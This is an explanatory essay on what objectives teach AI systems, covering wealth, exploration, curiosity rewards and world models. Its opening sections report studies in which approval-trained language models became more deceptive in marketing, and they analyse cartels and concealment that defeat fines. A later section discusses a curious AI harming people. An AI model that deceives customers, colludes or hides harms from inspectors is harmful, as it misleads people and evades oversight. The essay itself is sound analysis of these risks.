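The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches in a set of 1,024 products. With one method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales hardly changed.

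El and Zou ran similar experiments with election campaigns and social media posts, and harmful content increased on nine of their ten measures across the two models. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became more popular. Training on approval can therefore make a model less honest even when it is told to be truthful. The gain in sales seems real, since people preferred one trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

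The models competed to have their pitch chosen over one other, and never had any money. No customer returned a watch case falsely described as silicone or remembered the lie the next time. Training on actual profits would include some of these costs and might produce a more honest seller, especially one that depends on repeat customers. It might also teach a model which lies customers don't discover. Nobody has tested this with a capable model in a real market. The newer *Economy of Minds* selects prompts by what they earn, but the money comes from solving tasks, and there are no customers to deceive.

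### Weighing the case for wealth

Wealth has several advantages as an objective. Almost any skill can earn money, so a machine can't do well for long by mastering one game, and its designers don't have to write a list of tasks. The machine can always earn more, and doing nothing usually costs it money. Buyers have their own reasons to check what they pay for, whereas the author of a benchmark has to anticipate every loophole. Kelly's result also shows that a careful investor has a direct incentive to predict accurately.

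The strongest objection is that controlling a market can pay better than serving it. Suppose tourists buy 100 bottles of water a day at $1.80 and 80 bottles at Sol's proposed cartel price of $2.15. Each bottle costs the sellers $1.50, so the higher price raises their daily profit from $30 to $52. The tourists who still buy water lose $28, and if demand falls steadily with price, those who stop buying lose another $3.50. A machine trained on its balance would learn to form the cartel because the sellers gain $22, even though their customers lose $31.50 and total wealth falls by $9.50.

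Profits also pay for further control. A rich seller can survive a price war that ruins a poor one, or buy the supplier that its competitors depend on. An objective that is hard to satisfy has the advantage that the machine keeps learning, but the machine also keeps seeking more wealth no matter how much it has.

### What law, liability and prices could repair

Charging for harm is the most direct fix. If the city charges the robot's owner $60 for polluting the stream, the owner's $25 gain from pouring out the dirty water becomes a $35 loss, so the robot will dispose of it properly. If the owner also received the value of every benefit to others, the owner's gain would equal the wealth created. Patents and prizes partly do this for inventions such as the cleaning method. But somebody has to measure the damage, and a machine charged only for measured damage has a reason to pollute where nobody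 measures it.

How well a fine deters a machine depends on the chance of being caught and on what the machine maximises. Suppose inspectors catch one false bill in ten. For a machine that maximises expected wealth, a false $50 bill is worth sending unless the fine exceeds $500. For a machine with $1,000 that maximises log wealth, a fine of about $405 is enough to deter it. A machine with only $100 can't pay either fine, so if it maximises expected wealth, the threat won't deter it unless its owner is liable for the rest.

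Heavier fines also make concealment more valuable. If a $1 fake timesheet cuts the machine's chance of detection to one in a hundred, a $500 fine costs it only $5 on average, and the false bill is profitable again. El and Zou note that the public usually bears the costs of deceptive marketing, and that companies may be held accountable only when a court finds them liable.

Designers can subtract known harms from the reward without waiting for the law. This is fairly easy in a simulation. Vending-Bench could deduct unpaid refunds and the value of goods that a model kept without paying, because the simulator can keep a complete record. In a real shop, the designers would have to discover these harms first, and the machine would often have information about them that the designers lacked.

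These repairs work best for harms that people can detect, price and trace to one seller. They are less effective against wealth that a machine gains legally and then uses to influence the rules. Hayek's agents could become rich, but they couldn't change the auction's rules. A rich company can lobby for weaker pollution laws, and a machine that maximises the company's wealth would have a reason to help.

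## When an objective leads to exploration

A machine that earns money by selling things has to find out what people will buy, even though nobody pays it for finding out. Exploration is then a sub-goal of earning money. Designers can also reward exploration directly, as Sutton did when he proposed including a growing understanding of the environment in the reward. They need to do this only if the machine would otherwise explore too little.

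### What information is worth

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. The known arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing. The unknown arm also pays 1 or nothing, but its probability of paying is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An agent with a single pull has no reason to prefer either arm, because both pay 0.5 on average.

An agent with two pulls should start with the unknown arm. If the arm pays, its estimated probability rises to 2/3, so the agent should pull it again. If it pays nothing, the estimate falls to 1/3, so the agent should switch to the known arm. The expected total is

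0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 1.083

An agent that starts with the known arm expects a total reward of only 1.0, because it learns nothing from that pull. The difference of 0.083 is the value of information, which comes entirely from the chance that the first result changes the second choice. The agent should even accept a slightly lower expected reward on the first pull to get it. With two pulls, starting with the unknown arm is better if the known arm's probability of reward is below 0.556.

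Information is worth more to an agent with more pulls left. With three pulls, the best plan earns an average of 1.667, compared with 1.5 from the known arm alone. An agent that already knew the unknown arm's true probability would average 0.625 per pull, so over 100 pulls exploration could add at most 12.5 to the 50 that the known arm pays. Discounting makes information worth less. With two pulls, the value of information is 0.083 × γ, which is zero when γ = 0.

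The agent must also be able to use what it learns. If it forgets the first result, or if the machine changes the unknown arm's probability after every pull, both plans earn 1.0. The agent must also be able to recover from mistakes. If the machine breaks permanently whenever the unknown arm pays nothing, starting with that arm earns only 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. The AIXI agent that sat still to avoid a possible trap made the same kind of calculation with far more pessimistic beliefs.

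### Exploration from reward alone

Most reinforcement learning programs don't calculate the value of information. Their designers make them explore in other ways, such as by adding occasional random actions or a bonus for unfamiliar situations. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent could learn to explore from the task's reward alone. They expected that it could if the same task came up repeatedly, the agent remembered earlier rounds, and training gave an action credit for rewards in later rounds.

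The agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, retrained to predict the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and results. One task was a slot machine with three arms. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more for getting there in fewer steps. In the full setup, the odds or the grid stayed the same for 30 rounds on average. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means playing with full knowledge of the task.

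| Setup | Slot machine | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New task every round | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory cut from 1,024 tokens to 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory cut to 32 tokens | −0.05 | not reported |
| Only the current round's reward counts | about the same | 0.41 |

Without repetition or memory, the advantage over random play disappeared, as expected from the two-arm example. Frozen Lake needs more memory because each round takes more steps. With all three conditions, the slot-machine agent also beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. This standard exploration method draws a random guess for each arm's payoff from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess.

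The last row is surprising because an agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to gather information for the next one. On the slot machine, it still tried different arms early on and settled down later. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the network's predictions vary so erratically with the exact record of past events that they act like random guesses, which would make the agent approximate Thompson sampling by accident. They acknowledge that they have no theory to support this. In Frozen Lake, where a good route takes many steps, this accidental exploration worked poorly compared with that of agents that had a reason to explore.

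Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent on records of random actions, so it didn't have to explore for itself during training. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from reward when to explore, but not that reward alone would have led it to gather the experience it learned from. They also measured exploration mainly by the final score, which is an indirect measure. Some agents wasted time walking into walls, and others found the goal early by luck and stopped looking for a better route.

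### Reinforcement learning of language models

When a language model practises mathematics by reinforcement learning, it usually makes several separate attempts at a problem and can't use what it found in one attempt during another. This removes much of the reason to explore. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@256 gives an idea of the range of problems the model can solve.

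*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that base models could already produce the solutions that the same models gave after reinforcement learning. The range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training went on.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report the same pattern for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also built a hybrid in which the base model generates most of the text. Where the two models' preferred next tokens differ, about 4% of the time, the hybrid uses the trained model's token.

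| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

Training nearly doubled the success rate on a single attempt, but the advantage was gone by 256 attempts. The trained model's answers were also more alike. A set of sixteen had 3.2 different openings on average, down from 15.6 before training.

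Rewarding a model for each attempt separately can reduce the variety of methods it tries. Suppose algebra solves 60% of a set of problems and drawing a diagram solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which will work. With one attempt at each problem, it does best by always using algebra, because choosing at random solves only 50%. With ten attempts at each problem, algebra alone still solves 60%, while choosing at random each time solves 99.9%. Scoring each attempt separately therefore encourages the model to give up on diagrams.

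The hybrid kept nearly all of the improvement on single attempts and solved more problems when given 256, which suggests that better reasoning doesn't require a loss of variety. The size of its advantage with 256 attempts is uncertain, since the 95% interval for its lead over the trained model runs from 0.8 to 11 percentage points and the interval for its lead over the base model includes zero. The hybrid also has to run two models at every step. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that training creates solutions the base model could never find.

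The trained model may well explore more within a single answer. It wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before checking a step, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places, its success rate fell from 10% to 4.5%. Reconsidering helps only at the right moment, just as trying the unknown arm helps only when the result can still change a decision.

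Very hard problems are a further obstacle. Many training methods multiply each update by an attempt's advantage over the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by finding problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on worked solutions to 20 such problems before returning to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

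The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this gain doesn't show that reward alone can widen a model's range. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did widen it. The models in both 2026 experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tests were in mathematics. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that reward works well for making a rare success common, but a model that never succeeds needs another source of new attempts.

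### Four ways to reward curiosity

Intrinsic rewards are one such source. The most common ones are

- prediction error = −log₂ p(o)
- learning progress = error before an update − error after it
- information gain = the sum over possible worlds w of p(w) × log₂(p(w)/q(w))
- empowerment = the largest possible value of H(O) − H(O | A)

Prediction error applies the weather forecasters' penalty to the agent's own forecast of an observation o. For information gain, q(w) and p(w) are the probabilities the agent gave a world w before and after the observation. H is entropy, the average surprise, and H(O | A) is the entropy of a later observation O for someone who knows which actions A the agent took. Empowerment therefore measures how much the agent's actions can influence its later observations.

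In this example, two televisions have eight pictures each. One picks a picture at random, and the other lets the agent choose with a remote control. After the agent has learned how both work, the rewards per picture are as follows.

| Reward | Random television | Television with a remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 3 bits | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 |
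| Empowerment | 0 | 3 bits |

An agent that seeks prediction error will watch the random television forever. This is the noisy-television problem. It arises because surprise has two sources:

expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

On the slot machine, the first pull of either arm has an expected surprise of 1 bit. For the unknown arm, 0.28 bits of this is information about the arm's probability and 0.72 is noise, while for the known arm all of it is noise. The expected surprise is the same for both, so an agent that seeks surprise has no reason to prefer the unknown arm, even though that is the one it could learn about.

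In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents to seek prediction error in games and simulations. Some of the behaviour looked purposeful. A simulated robot learned something like juggling. Two agents playing Pong against each other learned to play long rallies, perhaps because a rally keeps producing new positions, while a lost point leads back to a familiar start.

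Burda and colleagues also put the television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents did learn to reach the goal reliably if the experiment ran long enough. The researchers point out that anything the agent's model is too weak to predict, or that depends on something the agent can't see, attracts it in the same way, even if the environment isn't truly random.

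Researchers knew about the problem long before then. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the first remedy, from the same year, was to reward learning progress, meaning errors that shrink over time. A later method ignored anything the agent's actions couldn't affect, such as a television that changed by itself, but it failed when the agent had a remote control that switched to a random channel. Rewarding the agent for visiting places it had rarely been worked in small grids but is impractical when almost every view is new.

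Another method, random network distillation, rewards observations that a network has not yet learned to encode. In a test in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Random network distillation gave its highest rewards for watching, although its supporters had claimed that it solved the problem. Adding a memory of past surprises helped, and the version with this memory was the only curiosity method in the test to beat an agent without curiosity, though by a small margin.

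### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs no teacher or outside reward, because its only goal is to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, it considers all computable environments, and it maximises expected surprise. This works well in a world without chance, where surprise contains no noise and equals information gain, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms. In a world with chance, noise distracts the agent from working out which environment it is in, a weakness that *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also describes.

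Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain as the agent's objective. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. It also has no incentive to use the delusion box.

No computer could run this agent exactly, so it is mainly useful as a standard for comparison. It shows that curiosity doesn't have to lead to the noisy-television problem. To tell noise from information, an agent needs beliefs about which world it is in and a reward for improving them. Most practical methods avoid keeping such beliefs because they take so much computation.

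### The alarm environment

Burda's agents might have failed because they learned imperfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) removes this explanation by working out what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the agent gets no report, but the display stays on. The agent uses buttons to control the digit on the display, and its colour is random. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, and in both modes it notices if the alarm rings.

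Inspection seems more informative than play. To compare precisely what two policies learn, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the records from one could substitute for the experience of the other. Someone with records from an agent that inspected can produce records like those of an agent that played by copying the alarm observations and simulating the display from its known rule. The generated records have the same probabilities as real ones from play mode, whether or not the alarm ever rings.

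The reverse is impossible. Suppose an agent has checked the alarm 1,000 times and it has never rung. The agent's records are the same whether the alarm will ring at check 2,000 or never, so a procedure that uses them to fake an inspection report must output "yes, it will ring" with the same probability x in both worlds. It is then wrong with probability x if the alarm never rings and 1 − x if it does. Its worst-case error is lowest at x = 0.5, where it is wrong half the time in either world. More checks don't help, because the alarm could always ring after the last one.

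In general, the error in replacing experience T with records E is

error(E, T) = the lowest, over all procedures, of the largest distance in any possible world

The distance, or error, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the real and imitated records. A policy explores at least as well as another if it can eventually make this error arbitrarily small for everything the other policy could have recorded. An agent that inspects with probability s reproduces the report with an error of (1 − s)/2.

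The phrase "in any possible world" matters a great deal here. For the rewards that depend on beliefs, the agent starts with a 50% belief that the alarm will ring and considers longer delays less likely. After ten silent checks, that belief falls to 1 in 1,025. Someone who cares about average accuracy could reasonably say that the playing agent has learned nearly everything, only more slowly, but it never catches up by Viteri and colleagues' stricter criterion.

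| What the agent maximises | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations, over at least 64 steps | Play | The display keeps varying |
| Prediction error, discounted | Play | The colour stays unpredictable |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged | Play | The buttons control the digit |
| Information gain, discounted | Inspect | The report changes its beliefs at once |
| Information gain, total without discounting | Either | Both modes eventually yield 2 bits on average |

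The reward for a rare observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen it. A blank seen 99 times earns 0.1, while a digit-colour pair seen eight times earns 0.33. After an inspection, nearly every observation is a blank. The empowerment-seeking agent would keep a working button rather than find out whether the alarm will ring.

Orseau and colleagues had already noted that agents seeking prediction error are attracted to noise. The new paper shows that even an agent with a perfect forecast and unlimited time to optimise would make the wrong choice, and that the same machine also misleads agents rewarded for novelty or for control. Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in three other objectives, using separate small environments. For example, an agent rewarded for spreading its time evenly over different states moved to random, uninformative states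 and never took the test that would have shown how its world worked.

### When rewards for changed beliefs work

Rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs is safer, but how one measures the change matters. Suppose four yes-or-no facts are unknown, which gives 16 equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four facts immediately. Another reveals only three, one at a time. Viteri and colleagues compare four measures, and their formulas give these totals.

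| Measure of change in beliefs | Four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier (squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots of probabilities) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3.00 |

An agent that maximises the Hellinger or absolute measure chooses to learn less. When facts arrive gradually, the probability of a wrong answer often rises before it falls, say from 1/16 to 1/8 and then to 0. The absolute measure counts both the rise and the fall, so the temporary rise increases the total. Information gain and the Brier measure each add up, on average, to the difference between the agent's certainty at the end and at the beginning, so the temporary rise adds nothing to their totals.

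Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain and total Brier gain reward every real improvement in exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each one a nonzero probability. The proof depends on there being a smallest probability. With 16 equally likely worlds, for example, an average error of 0.001 means the error in any one world is at most 0.016. The alarm environment has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so the average error can approach zero while the error in some worlds remains large. The proof also extends to some infinite sets of worlds, under restrictive conditions.

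The result for learning progress is less complete. In the one example found, a reward for better compression of past observations allows an uninformative choice, but only when the designer fixes the compressor without knowing which worlds are possible.

They also constructed a score that rewards every improvement, whatever the set of worlds:

score = 1 − the weighted sum of the errors in reproducing a list of other experiments

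No algorithm can calculate this score in general, and someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose an agent can read only one of two unknown facts and then learns nothing more from its observations. Neither choice is more informative, so the weights determine which fact it reads. The designers therefore have to decide what matters more, as they do with universal intelligence.

In tests on 22 small sets of worlds, planning to minimise the average of these errors beat the Brier measure in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. This is weak evidence of a practical advantage, because Viteri and colleagues designed the comparison after inspecting the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins. (They used AI assistants throughout, including for the proofs.) The mathematical examples are more persuasive, but they concern an agent that gets one irreversible choice. A robot that could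 inspect first and play later would lose much less by preferring play.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has suggested that curiosity could make AI safe. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because that is more interesting than "a bunch of rocks". He said that killing everyone would gain the AI a tiny number of extra robots or solar panels but lose it all the information associated with humanity. He added that these are probabilities, not certainties.

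The strongest part of the argument is that extinction is irreversible. An agent that values information has a reason not to destroy a source of it, just as Orseau's agent avoids traps. If people use few of the AI's resources and keep producing new things to learn, leaving them alive could be the better choice even for an AI that doesn't care about them.

But the AI would compare people with the most interesting thing it could make from the same land, energy and matter, not with rocks. Patel raised this point, and Musk replied that variety matters too, so one more identical robot would be worth less than humanity. Patel answered that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot. If the AI valued variety, it would have a reason to keep some people, but we could infer little about how many it would keep or how they would live. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a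 supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related objection that happy, healthy and free people aren't a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

How people would fare also depends on which kind of curiosity the AI has. If it seeks prediction error, television static is more rewarding than conversation. If it seeks empowerment, it has a reason to control people. Seeking information gain is the most promising, but the gain declines as the AI learns. On the slot machine, the first pull of the unknown arm yields 0.28 bits on average and the hundredth only about 0.007. The decline would be slower with people, because they are far more complicated than a slot machine and keep changing. For the AI to keep studying them, though, the decline would have to be slower than for everything else it could study with the same resources.

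In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also scan everyone and study simulations, which would preserve the information but not the people. This is a serious problem for Musk's argument, because even a perfect measure of information gain doesn't include what an experiment does to its subjects, so an AI maximizing it would have a reason to cause a famine in a city to learn how the city behaves.

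Patel compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees, whose territory humans haven't tried to expand. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them. That is true, but humans have also experimented on chimpanzees, and curiosity explains the experiments better than it explains the protected zones.

Musk also expects truth-seeking to help, since a rocket with an error in its design will blow up. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered real physics, so being right about nature doesn't make anyone's aims good. Musk answered that many of them were trapped in those systems. But an AI could understand physics perfectly and still lie to people about what it was doing. Valuing truth also doesn't always mean valuing it for itself. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* notes that people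 most often want truth because it helps them make useful predictions. An AI that learned to seek truth as a sub-goal would be interested in people only as far as this interest helped with its other goals.

Training might not produce the intended curiosity. Alexander imagines an AI that is rewarded for curious behaviour, such as uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might instead learn to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. Once powerful enough, it could do this by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. He admits that some of his scenarios are exaggerated, but the underlying problem is the same as in CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could earn the reward by learning to seek either one.

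Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. That would give the owner a lot of power, which Musk wanted to avoid. Musk could instead combine curiosity with a rule against harming people. The rule would provide most of the protection, and xAI would have to specify it as carefully as for an AI with any other goal.

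## How world models, efficiency and resource-seeking follow from an objective

A machine with a reward for curiosity learns about the world for the sake of learning, but one with another objective may learn the same things because it needs them to reach its goal. It may also have to save effort and gather resources. How much it does any of these things depends on its objective.

### Whether every good controller is a model

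A world model predicts what will follow from actions, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that a good regulator has to be a model of whatever it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps something under control, such as a thermostat. If the claim were true, designers could get a world model by rewarding almost any kind of control.

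Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that some good regulators are models, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Suppose a controller sees whether the weather is cold, mild or hot and then sets the heater in a greenhouse. Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the resulting temperature, which is 0 if the temperature is always the same. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem is about the simplest of the controllers that minimise this entropy. Such a controller must be a simplified image of the system, with one heater setting for each kind of weather. A controller that picks at random between two equally good settings does just as well, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is needlessly complicated.

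Even the simplest controller may not model anything. If closing the shutters keeps the greenhouse at the same temperature in all weather, the simplest controller always closes them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem would count this fixed response as a model of the weather. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the temperature is, so a controller that always keeps the greenhouse at the same plant-killing temperature gets a perfect score. The proof assumes that the controller sees the complete state of the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

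Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker notion of a model. They call a machine a good regulator if it can start in a condition from which it and its surroundings stay within acceptable limits forever. An observer can then interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs that change consistently as signals arrive from its sensors. For example, an observer can interpret a thermostat with its heater on as believing that the room is cool. But the interpretation may give a machine only the trivial belief that anything is possible, which explains how very simple robots can do their tasks with no apparent model. Neither theorem shows that a good regulator can predict what would happen if it acted differently.

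### World models in agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. The agent receives each goal as an instruction, such as to go to the kitchen, switch on the dishwasher and return to the charger. A goal's depth is the number of stages in it. The result requires only that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 64% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would reach 80% of the time.

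The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the effects of each action have fixed probabilities. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out the traps that are a problem for AIXI. Under these assumptions, someone who gives the agent a series of goals and watches its choices can work out the probabilities of each action's effects.

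Suppose an office door sticks and opens on 70% of pushes. The questioner has the cleaning robot commit to one of two goals for ten pushes. The first is to have the door open at most r times, and the second is to have it open more than r times. For r = 6, a perfect robot chooses the second goal, because the door has a 65% chance of opening at least seven times. For r = 7, it chooses the first, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. From this switch, the questioner can infer that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range shrinks to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

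A less competent robot reveals less. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose either goal at r = 6 and at r = 7, because the worse choice still has more than half the better one's chance of success. In general, if p is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability p | Goal depth n | Shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
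|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.004 |

The agent in the third row may fail far more often than a perfect one, but its behaviour must still contain an accurate model because the agent sometimes succeeds at very long tasks. In the last row, the possible error is more than four times the probability itself, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about rare events.

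The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. If pushing opens a door 70% of the time and pulling opens it 20% of the time, the agent pushes, as it would if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. The agent may have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

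They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to less general agents and to agents that can't see their whole environment.

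The theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the model. A huge table with the right action for every history and goal would also contain the door's probability, although the table never predicts anything. The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent becomes competent. It does weaken the case for Sutton's proposal to add understanding to the reward, because an agent that is good at enough long tasks has already acquired the relevant knowledge. But an agent that isn't yet good at them may need the extra reward to improve enough.

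### What a single reward requires

Most reinforcement learning agents have one reward function, not a large collection of goals. They need to know only about the parts of the world that affect their reward. In the food and water world, the agent had to learn where the water was because it couldn't eat while thirsty. If the room had also contained a clock, the agent could have ignored it.

MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, has a learned model of this selective kind. It turns what it has seen into internal numbers and predicts how they would change after each possible move. It uses these numbers to predict the reward, the value of the situation and the moves it would choose next. Training adjusts the whole system to make these three predictions accurate. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the internal numbers need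 not represent the state of the game in any other way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the part of the model that predicts changes has no training target of its own. The model can therefore predict a move's value correctly even if it is wrong about what the screen will show.

Researchers call such a model value-equivalent. For every policy in some chosen set, it must satisfy

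value of the policy in the model = value of the policy in the world

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, training that reduces MuZero's loss also reduces the difference between the two sides for the policy MuZero is following. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that the model evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly, which limited how much MuZero could improve its play by planning further. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours moves it already tends to make, for which the model is more accurate.

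This is compatible with the theorem about general agents, because their goals can refer to any state of the environment. If a cleaning robot's only reward is for litter, it can ignore the fish in the office aquarium. If people may also ask it to feed them, it has to learn what fish eat. The wider the range of goals, the more of the world the agent has to model. (Kelly's gambler likewise has a reason for accurate beliefs only about things it can bet on.)

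### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Prediction might seem to demand more knowledge than reward does, since a predictor has to get everything right. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

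Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to both masses and to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. Someone who knows the law can calculate forces as well as orbits, so Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the correct forces. Its predictions for other cases were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended only on a single mass m, as cos(cos(2.19m)). A comparison system that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly did learn Newton's law.

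Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks that predicted moves in the board game Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, as MuZero learns enough about a game to predict its score. Other researchers have recovered board positions from the internal activity of such networks. Vafa and colleagues reply that recovering information from a network doesn't show that the network relies on it for new tasks.

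The orbit failure came partly from how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions looked as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original network and found that its map of space was still distorted after training. They trained new networks on plain numbers, with noise added to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the networks could see. They then tried to read two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity, scoring each readout on a scale where 1 is perfect.

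| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Error in predicting the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

When the network could see many past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It had to work out the force when it could see only the last two. Over a short time, the next position is a straight-line continuation of the last two plus a correction proportional to the force, so a network that sees nothing else must calculate that correction to predict well.

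The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who picked networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the ones that hadn't learned the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that works with forces would handle unfamiliar situations better, but training rewards this ability only if the data includes such situations.

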